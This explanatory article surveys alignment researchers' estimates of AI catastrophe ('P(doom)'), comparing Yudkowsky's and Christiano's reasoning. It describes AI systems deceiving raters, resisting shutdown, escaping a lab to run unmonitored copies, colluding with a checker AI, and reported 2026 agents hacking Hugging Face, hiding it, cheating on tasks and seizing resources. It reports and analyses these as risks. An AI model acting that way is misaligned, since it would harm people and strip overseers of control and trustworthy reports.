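# How likely is AI catastrophe? The estimates of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers

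## What the estimates measure and how widely they spread

Alignment research is the part of computer science that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which leaves open whose values those are. Researchers call a system misaligned if it fails to do this. They worry most about superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. If a company built a misaligned superintelligence, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and some researchers expect that everyone would then die.

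Experts disagree widely about how likely AI catastrophe is. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Among alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky has come to represent the pessimistic view and Paul Christiano the hopeful one.

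Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that nobody will survive if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, as International Business Times Australia explains in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

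Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked for the US government's centre for AI standards, as Mint reports in *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. He has long been considered optimistic compared with other worried researchers, though some alignment researchers give much lower figures than he does. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a "meaningful risk" that humans irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term".

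The informal name for a person's estimate is P(doom), where P stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler was presumably the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn the public. The term reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views.

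### What a bare percentage leaves out

Hubinger's own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans was ">10% within the next decade", as quoted by Outlook India in *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years, while Christiano's is for a loss of control within one year, possibly without deaths. To compare any two estimates, a reader has to know the outcome, the time span, the condition assumed, and whether the speaker has adjusted for other people's opinions.

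"Doom" can mean human extinction, existential catastrophe or AI takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them. People might live in reasonable comfort after a takeover, and they might die out without one, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen. The essay *Taboo P(doom)* describes two hypothetical people who give the same probability of doom, although one expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies.

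The same forecasters give different figures for different outcomes. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and other experts. They gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI. Christiano told a podcast in 2023 that he saw a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and a 50/50 chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports both of his figures, but only the 50% appears in the headline.

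Time spans get lost just as easily. Hubinger's 10% covers the decade to 2036, but in the Irish Times article it became a forecast that all humans would be dead by 2030, apparently because the writer had merged it with a line in Coxon's post about "the end of the decade". If the danger is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, whereas 10% a year compounds to about 65% over a decade. PauseAI, a campaign group that keeps a *List of p(doom) values*, warns that many speakers specify no time horizon.

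Many published figures are conditional estimates, which assume something first. Write S for the event that somebody builds superintelligence and D for doom, however defined. Then

P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)

where P(D | S) means the probability of D given that S happens. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence would be fatal nine times in ten but sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds it this century. A colleague thinks it would be fatal two times in ten and is 90% sure that someone will build it. Leaving aside the danger from weaker AI, both arrive at 18%, from nearly opposite views of the technology.

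Some estimates also depend on what people do about the danger, and repeating them without that condition misstates what the speaker predicted. Soares told The Times that extinction was at least 95% likely if the world stays on its present course, as the Azerbaijani site Зеркало.az reported in *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, calls extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI laboratories fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

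Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives two estimates of the existential threat from AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as putting it at "more than 50 percent", but his usual public figure is 10–20%. The higher number is his private impression, based on his own reasoning, while the lower one allows for the fact that other informed people are less worried. Both are legitimate answers, but a list that mixes them is hard to interpret. If every expert adjusts towards the others, the published figures will be closer together than the estimates each expert reached alone. Hinton puts little weight on either number and, as Axios reported, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

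### Odds and Bayes' rule

Researchers often argue in odds, because odds show how much evidence a change of mind requires. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For example, 80% is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or odds of 4:1, while 50% is 1:1 and 20% is 1:4. Moving from 95% to 99% raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, multiplying them by about five, and requires as much evidence as moving from 50% to 84%.

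Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | event) ÷ P(evidence | no event)

The ratio of the two probabilities on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that her car battery is failing, and one cold morning the engine turns over slowly. If that happens on 80% of cold mornings with a failing battery and 20% with a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so she should now think the chance is 50%. A mechanic who began at 80% and saw the same thing should go from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%.

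The evidence has multiplied both people's odds by four, and they still disagree because they began far apart. They could also disagree about the ratio. If the mechanic knows that this model always starts slowly in the cold, the slow start gives him no reason to change his odds. Disputes about AI risk take both forms, and it is often hard to tell which from the percentages alone.

### Estimates by named researchers

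The table below lists the estimates from newest to oldest and describes the event each one refers to as exactly as the record allows. It marks estimates from before 2025 as historical because the people who made them may have changed their minds since.

Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave his figure in a talk in October 2026, which the tabloid RadarOnline reported in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and 80,000 Hours now introduces him as chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. For years he said "10–90%" because he did not feel able to place himself within that range, and then he decided that the honest course was to take the middle, 50%. The Ukrainian site Glavred relays this in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, where his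 50% is the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence, with no condition attached. In October 2026 he gave the same 50% on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. The two statements agree only if he regards its creation as almost certain, or if he never meant the number to be that exact, which seems likelier given how he reached it.

| Researcher | Date | Event estimated | Figure | Origin of the figure |
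|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within the next year | about 10% | Press report by Constantin |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity within ten years | one in three | Press report by RadarOnline |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Doom, if someone creates superintelligence | 50% | His post on X |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | over 10% | His post on X |
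| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | no number; close to certain | His book with Soares |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | "Doom", not defined further | 70–80% | Recorded interview |
| Andrew Critch, Center for Applied Rationality | November 2024 (historical) | "Doom", not defined further | 85% | Recorded debate |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | December 2023 (historical) | "Doom", not defined further | over 80% | Second-hand |
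| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | November 2023 (historical) | Catastrophic AI takeover | about 1% | Her essay with Quintin Pope |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | July 2023 (historical) | "Doom", not defined further | 10–90% | Second-hand |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 (historical) | AI takeover, no end date | 22% | His own post |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy | August 2022 (historical) | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon | between 10% and 90% | His own essay |

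Hubinger's figure is his personal view, and Anthropic has not adopted it, as Financial Express points out in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that a takeover would or would not happen, and he set the thresholds for high confidence at 10% and 90%. That range is hardly an estimate, but people compiling lists have copied it as his P(doom). They also tend to put Yudkowsky above 95%, which fits his argument, though he avoids stating that number.

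The entries for Kokotajlo, Critch, Hendrycks and Leike give no exact event, so there is little point in ranking them against the others. Comparisons mean more when the event is the same, as in autumn 2026, when Hubinger, Turner and Hinton each estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia. The three estimates range from odds of about 1:9 to 1:2, though Hubinger said "over" 10%, so his estimate may be closer to Turner's than 10% is. The estimates of AI takeover given in 2023 were much further apart. The odds implied by Christiano's 22% are nearly thirty times those implied by the 1% that Belrose and Pope gave seven months later.

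Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, writes in a passage quoted by The Irish Times that predictions like these vary widely "because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world. Some of the variation comes from people answering different questions, and to that extent she overstates the ignorance. But people who study the subject for a living still differ thirtyfold on roughly the same question, which supports her view more than it supports any single estimate in the table.

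Such a table also doesn't show the average opinion of alignment researchers. Journalists and podcast hosts probably ask the most alarmed people most often, and some researchers decline to answer. Neel Nanda, who researches AI risk, declined to give an interviewer an estimate because he had little confidence in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, includes his refusal in a collection of objections to the practice.

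### Objections to the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people worried about AI should stop using the term, mainly because it is ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work), or shortly after superintelligence, and King says it has about ten other meanings. Each meaning has its own cruxes (questions whose answers would substantially change a person's estimate), such as whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence at all, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. People who haven't said which event they mean can argue for a long time about the wrong one.

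A commenter under King's post gives an example of how this happens. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose control of their future. Bob thinks she means that AI will kill everyone, finds that absurd, and gives his own figure as 5%. Yet Bob thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and considers it an acceptable tradeoff. They agree almost completely about what will happen and disagree about whether it would be bad, but they can't tell either from the percentages they exchanged.

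For conversations with people who understand probability, King suggests naming the exact class of events, which removes most of the ambiguity and keeps the numbers. "The chance that AI kills all humans before 2036, if governments impose no new limits" is clumsy, but Alice and Bob could not misunderstand each other over it. His other complaints still apply. Many people find explicit probabilities odd, and attaching one to an odd claim makes both easier to dismiss. A high number also now marks the speaker as a member of one camp and draws attacks from the other. *In partial defence of p(doom)* replies that most people have never heard the arguments and do not know how worried the field is. An honest answer to "how likely is AI to kill everyone?" informs them of that worry and prompts them to ask why, which is a more useful question.

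Better definitions of "p(doom)" would address only some of Yudkowsky's objections to the term. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that people who give the same number may have very different models of how AI will develop, and that most have never had the training in prediction that would make their number meaningful. He also wants any estimate to depend on a stated course of action. When another forum member traced the habit of giving such numbers to his essay "Death with Dignity", which measured humanity's prospects in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), he answered that the essay was about changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

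Instead of P(doom), he would ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers of the thread found that question unclear too. Some asked whether he meant one government's policy or a treaty between many. Another asked whether a policy that "prevents" extinction may leave a risk of 50%, 10% or 1%, which nobody can answer without estimating a probability.

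## Yudkowsky's case for near-certain extinction

The lists that put Yudkowsky's estimate above 95% cite a 2023 press article. In his own writing, he describes the outcome in words rather than numbers, nearly always with a condition attached. He is still clearly confident, and he has explained why at length.

### What he has said about the odds

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. He realised in 2001 that it would not automatically be friendly to people, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard, according to the Japanese writer yomoyomo (2026) in an essay for WirelessWire. For some years afterwards he thought humanity had a fair chance. He has written that he worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely.

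By 1 April 2022 he no longer thought so, and that day he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but only the title and one of its answers were in jest. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that doubling its chance of survival would only take the chance "from 0% to 0%". Read literally, that puts the chance below 0.25%, because doubling anything larger would round up to 1%. He later denied that the essay contained an absolute number, so the line is probably an exaggeration by someone who thought the chance was very small.

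In his later statements, Yudkowsky specifies the conditions under which he expects extinction. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI "under present conditions", he expects every human and all other life on Earth to die shortly afterwards. The central sentence of his book with Soares, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, is a similar prediction about AI built using "anything remotely like current techniques". When Senator Bernie Sanders asked him in a March 2026 video what it would mean for AI to discard humans, he answered that Sanders should assume everyone dies.

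Soares and other MIRI colleagues sometimes use weaker words. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with current methods. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calls it "the most likely outcome", which could mean a probability of 60% or 99%. The milder wording probably reflects the audience more than any doubt. In 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but Datta (2026), reviewing the book for Business Standard, notes that they thought it a severe understatement.

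The book's bluntness was deliberate. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have long avoided sounding alarmist and that someone eventually has to say what is happening. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believes that the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language. But the book's title does not exaggerate Yudkowsky's view for the public, since he was just as pessimistic in 2022, when he was writing for forum readers who already knew the arguments.

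His fullest account of the reasons is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of obstacles that he introduced as poorly organised "individual rants". A passage in MIRI's edited version explains much of his confidence. He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that anyone who could get the risk of killing everybody below "roughly certain" could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. On this view, hardly any way of building superintelligence carries a middling risk, because most people will live if the builders understand what they are doing and everyone will die if they don't. Unlike Yudkowsky, someone who accepts this and still gives an estimate of 40% must be unsure which of the two situations we are in.

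### Why training would not give an AI the right goals

Companies train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, let it produce outputs, score these with a formula called a loss function, and shift the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the score. After very many repetitions, the system does well on the training examples. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss summary of the book, compares this to breeding. The score depends only on the system's outputs. Nobody writes a goal into the numbers or can yet identify one by examining them.

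Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would have produced a red barn during training, so its score can't be used to tell them apart.

Their main evidence is human evolution. Over an enormous number of generations, natural selection favoured only traits that helped leave descendants, yet it produced people who want sex, sweet food and the company of friends, and who use contraception. *AGI Ruin* presents this as the only known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence, and the resulting minds did not adopt the goal they were optimised for.

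Critics of the comparison answer that evolution rewarded people for having descendants but never for caring about them. AI developers can look ahead, train a system in situations that they expect to matter, and penalise specific behaviour directly. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection in *AGI Ruin*, where he complains that people who think machine training is different rely on examples that involve no general intelligence and give little weight to the one example that does. He is right that human evolution is the closest case available. But it is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see how often it would turn out the same way, so it is weak evidence for anything near certainty.

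Yudkowsky thinks that even a system that learned to pursue its training score exactly would be dangerous. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and a system that predicts their ratings perfectly will learn those errors too. An AI could also get a high rating by deceiving the rater or taking control of the rating, so a high rating does not prove that the AI did what the rater wanted.

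This may not matter while a system is weak, because a slightly wrong goal then leads to only slightly wrong behaviour. The argument then holds that as the system becomes more capable, its behaviour moves further from what was intended. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human diet. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, because of the foods available to them. Once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily.

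*AGI Ruin* gives a theoretical reason to expect that, as an AI system becomes more general, its competence will carry over into new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, training corrects the belief, and the correction helps with many other tasks. But a slightly wrong goal goes uncorrected if it produces the right behaviour in training. This argument is harder to test than the evolutionary comparison. Critics point out that current chatbots are mostly friendly, including in conversations unlike anything in their training. Yudkowsky answers that some problems will only show up in much more capable systems.

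He did try to estimate how many. Among the problems he expected in superintelligence was an AI changing its visible behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He reasoned that if this problem appears at a typical time, about half of the others will first appear after it. Something like it has now appeared well before superintelligence. *Ex–Google engineer hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they had done. This is better than he expected, because researchers can study concealment in systems that are not yet lethal. But by his own guess, about half of the problems are still to come.

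### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

An AI could kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Humans are made of atoms it could use, and they might try to stop it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and influence, and impossible to achieve if the AI has been switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Watson's summary compares it to having to stop for petrol wherever you are driving.

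At the meeting with Sanders, Daniel Kokotajlo compared the danger to habitat loss. Humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to, because they wanted the land for something else. One of the senator's staff asked why people could not simply turn the AI off. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent AI would notice any move to do so and would not kill the people running the power stations while it needed them.

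Developers could try to escape this in two ways, but *AGI Ruin* argues that both fail for now. The first is to give an AI exactly the values humanity would want it to have, so that nobody would need to correct it. Yudkowsky thinks those values are far too complicated to teach at the first attempt. The second is to build an AI that has imperfect values but accepts correction, a property known as corrigibility. He considers this less hopeless but still unworkable, because accepting a shutdown conflicts with nearly everything else a capable planner is good at. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps addition, and then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may repeat the exception in training but drop it when given unfamiliar sums.

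MIRI's researchers looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down, and they did not find one. This shows that the problem is hard to formalise, but not that a trained system would resist being shut down, since many useful properties of trained systems have no simple mathematical description either.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives more direct evidence from the past year. It describes swarms of AI agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, though researchers disagree about what goals the agents were pursuing.

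Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not fight back, and they illustrate this with two scenarios that they do not offer as predictions. *AGI Ruin* assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system with an internet connection could pay or persuade somebody to assemble biological materials for it, and then build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In the book, a fictional AI escapes its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, and eventually releases a virus. Soares told a podcast that a real superintelligence would probably move faster. He compared his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure he would lose but much less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

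### A single attempt, with competitors close behind

Engineers usually make difficult things safe by letting early versions fail and correcting the mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger from AI comes from losing this option. At some level of ability, an unaligned system can kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to train and test at a level where failure is harmless, then rely on the results at a level where it is not. He has compared the running system to a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down. He returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay on "irretrievability", which the Doom Debates podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026) discusses.

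The argument allows that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems. It requires only that the change from weak to dangerous systems is large enough to introduce problems that the earlier work did not cover. Christiano disputes this in his point-by-point answer to the list, partly because he expects weaker systems to fail in informative ways first. The speed of the change also matters. *AGI Ruin* calls fast gains in ability likely, but Watson's summary says the book's thesis does not depend on an abrupt jump, only on systems continuing to improve until they surpass us in every area.

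*AGI Ruin* argues that a careful company would not avert the danger by building only weak and harmless systems. It compares them to a sponge, which is also harmless but does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Powerful computer chips are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

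So he thought the leader would have to use its AI for something large enough to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, and used it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. An AI that could do it would be strong enough to kill everyone if its goals were wrong, and he thinks no weaker system would be enough. The competition is easy to observe, but the claim that only a pivotal act could end it is less certain, because it assumes that governments won't step in. Yudkowsky has since put most of his effort into persuading them to.

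### Why solving one problem would barely help

Suppose that survival requires solutions to ten separate problems and that each has an even chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all ten is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If a brilliant research group then solves one of them, the chance doubles to about 0.2%. The numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky believes we are in this kind of situation. This is why "Death with Dignity" measured progress in log-odds, where doubling the odds counts as one bit of progress from any starting point. One bit raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%.

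Yudkowsky's example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI is computing from the numbers inside it. If it succeeded, a company could discover that its new system may be planning to deceive its operators. "Death with Dignity" predicts that management would hesitate but carry on, because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close. *AGI Ruin* considers a company that refuses to run the system. It argues that knowing this system is dangerous would not tell the company how to build a safe one, and that somebody less careful would build a dangerous one two years later anyway.

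*AGI Ruin* objects to three safeguards that a developer might combine so that disaster would require all of them to fail. It argues that training the AI against a detector of hostile thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. A second AI assigned to check the first one's designs might gain more by striking a deal with the first than by reporting it. And people asked to approve every plan cannot judge one whose consequences they are unable to work out.

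These objections all arise because the system is more intelligent than the people and programs overseeing it. Three safeguards that each fail half the time, for unrelated reasons, all fail together 12.5% of the time. That rises to 50% if they fail in exactly the same circumstances, because the second and third then add no protection. Yudkowsky expects many safeguards to fail at roughly the same moment, when the system's ability increases sharply. Each would have worked until then, so the developer's test results would look reassuring.

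### A halt as the way out

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science would solve alignment if it had a century and unlimited attempts. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. He expects the solutions to be simple once someone has found them, as happened with neural networks. For decades, researchers built these networks around a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid, before they discovered that a very simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better. On this view, the remaining chance of survival depends on getting more time.

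According to *AGI Ruin*, even an agreement by every powerful developer to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and AI software stopped worldwide. In 2022 Yudkowsky saw no prospect of that. MIRI has since reorganised itself to try to bring about such a halt. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. A year later Bensinger and colleagues listed among their key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

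They want a worldwide ban backed by the threat of force. Soares said on a podcast, as Gioino reports, that countries should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons. He could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing one. He also said that with an unlimited budget he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, reports that various officials in Washington agree with Yudkowsky and Soares but lack the power to act unless many more join them, in the United States and elsewhere.

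Soares is nearly certain that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. But when Nicholas Thompson, the podcast's host, asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". He also said that he does not think extinction is inevitable. These estimates are consistent because superintelligence might not be built. If extinction is 95% likely given that somebody builds it within ten years, the chance that somebody does has to be at least 53% for the overall risk to exceed one half. So Soares must think it more likely than not that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade. In his answer to Thompson, he gave no upper limit and did not say how much of the remaining probability he assigns to a halt and how much to slow technical progress.

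Yudkowsky's ten-year estimate is much closer to other researchers' estimates than his conditional estimate is. Alex Turner, for instance, gives a one in three chance of the same event over the same period.

### What reviewers doubt

William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book, thinks the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and suggests a range of 1% to 40%. His range includes takeovers in which people survive, and it doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence, so it isn't directly comparable with the book's thesis. The gap is still very large, since the odds at 95% (19:1) are about 28 times the odds at 40% (2:3).

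The main objection to Yudkowsky's confidence is that his argument has several disputed steps, and a person who is slightly unsure of each should be quite unsure of the conclusion. Suppose five separate things could prevent a catastrophe, such as training working better than feared, or a frightening near-miss leading governments to shut the projects down. If each has an 80% chance of failing, regardless of what happens to the others, there is only a 33% chance that all five fail. For that chance to reach 95%, each would need about a 99% chance of failing. MacAskill therefore recommends taking many technical and political measures at once, each of which lowers the risk a little.

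This is the same arithmetic as for safeguards, and it gives the wrong answer if the five things tend to fail together, as Yudkowsky believes they do. He thinks an AI intelligent enough to defeat its training could also avoid a near-miss by behaving well until it was sure of winning. MacAskill's recommendation makes sense if the failures are largely independent, but correlated failures would support Yudkowsky's demand for a halt. Multiplying probabilities also has critics, who are discussed again with Joseph Carlsmith's calculation.

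Other reviewers think Yudkowsky and Soares have misunderstood what an AI is. According to yomoyomo's summary of his review in The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker finds the idea of superintelligence vague and accuses them of treating language models too much like people. He argues that a machine that seeks endless resources and removes whoever stands in its way has the desires of a billionaire, which Silicon Valley has projected onto its products. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* similarly objects that much of the argument works only if AI systems will have real intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares had dismissed that question, writing that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary".

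Stockfish beats people at chess without anyone having to settle what it wants, so superhuman performance does not seem to require consciousness. But it has never tried to obtain a faster computer or prevent anyone from closing the program. Bensinger and colleagues' argument requires an AI that pursues its aims in the world at large, as Stockfish does on the board. They think a superintelligence would very likely do this, and the behaviour of AI agents in 2026 supports their view more than chess does.

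Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more general reply to the charge of overconfidence. Soares's comparison with Carlsen is meant to show that an outcome can be predictable when the route to it is not. In chess, though, the rules guarantee that the opponent is trying to beat you, and reviewers dispute whether a superintelligence would be an opponent at all. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky considered the possibility that he was wrong about something fundamental. He wrote that he expected to be wrong about many things, but that when people are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, their rocket usually explodes earlier than they feared rather than going where they wanted on half the fuel. Ignorance does make failure more likely when only a few designs succeed, as with rockets. But if many different kinds of AI would leave people alive, being wrong about the details should make a forecaster less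 certain of extinction.

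## Christiano's estimates from 2019 to 2026

Paul Christiano has long thought that nobody knows enough about AI to be nearly certain of either extinction or survival. He gives numbers more readily than Yudkowsky does, but not always for the same event or the same number of years. Most of the large differences among his figures (10% in 2019, 22% and 46% in 2023, 4% and then 10% in 2026) therefore don't reflect changes of opinion.

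### A tenth of the future's value

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked Christiano why anyone should spend effort on the risks of AI. He replied that our failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, according to the transcript in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both come to 10%, so his figure was not a probability of extinction. He said he had made the number up, but that it was less than 50%, and more than 10% if AI came soon. It covered only cases in which developers try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to, which leaves out most of what people normally worry about.

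Christiano used the number in a rough calculation. He thought a thousand people working for twenty years might halve the risk, from 10% to 5%. One more person might contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or 1/20,000 of the future's total value, which he called a good deal.

Christiano thought the risk was fairly low because there were several chances to avoid a catastrophe. He called these chances saving throws, after the dice rolls that let characters escape harm in role-playing games. There may be no real problem. If there is one, developers may cope with it simply by trying. If trying is not enough, researchers may work out a solution on paper beforehand, and if they can't, people may refuse to build systems that would destroy what they value. Even an unaligned AI might turn out not to be so bad, though he said this possibility contributed little to his estimate.

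Christiano gave odds of about 2:1, or 67%, that a real problem exists. For the total expected loss to be 10%, the loss in those cases must average 15%. He therefore expected the other things that could go right to preserve most of the future's value even if the problem was real. He knew that this made him less worried than anyone at MIRI and more worried than almost everyone else.

Multiplying probabilities like these assumes that the failures are independent, which was also the weak point in MacAskill's case against Yudkowsky. Christiano saw this problem and thought it could make the estimated risk too low or too high. A civilisation that botches the technical work is also more likely to botch the decision not to build, so everything may well fail at once. But he thought partial successes, which count for nothing on Yudkowsky's view, could add up. If the problem is a bit easier than people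 feared, researchers understand it fairly well and companies are fairly careful, that may be enough to avoid catastrophe.

By December 2021 Christiano's estimate was 10–20%. He told Filan, who hosts the alignment podcast AXRP, that this was again an expected loss and that it did not assume alignment would fail. In early 2023 people were quoting 10–20% as his probability of disaster. That is a different quantity, but the two are roughly equal because he thought humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential if alignment failed completely.

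### The tree of April 2023

More serious misreadings followed that spring, when headlines reduced his podcast figures to a 50% chance of doom. In April 2023 he published a post to clear up the confusion, giving separate probabilities for separate events. These probabilities form a tree, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a follow-up on LessWrong, shows in diagrams.

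- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%
  - AI takeover: 22%
    - by AI systems that humans build: 15%
    - by smarter systems that those AI systems build later: 7%
  - Most humans die for reasons other than a takeover: 9%
  - Other permanent damage: 15%

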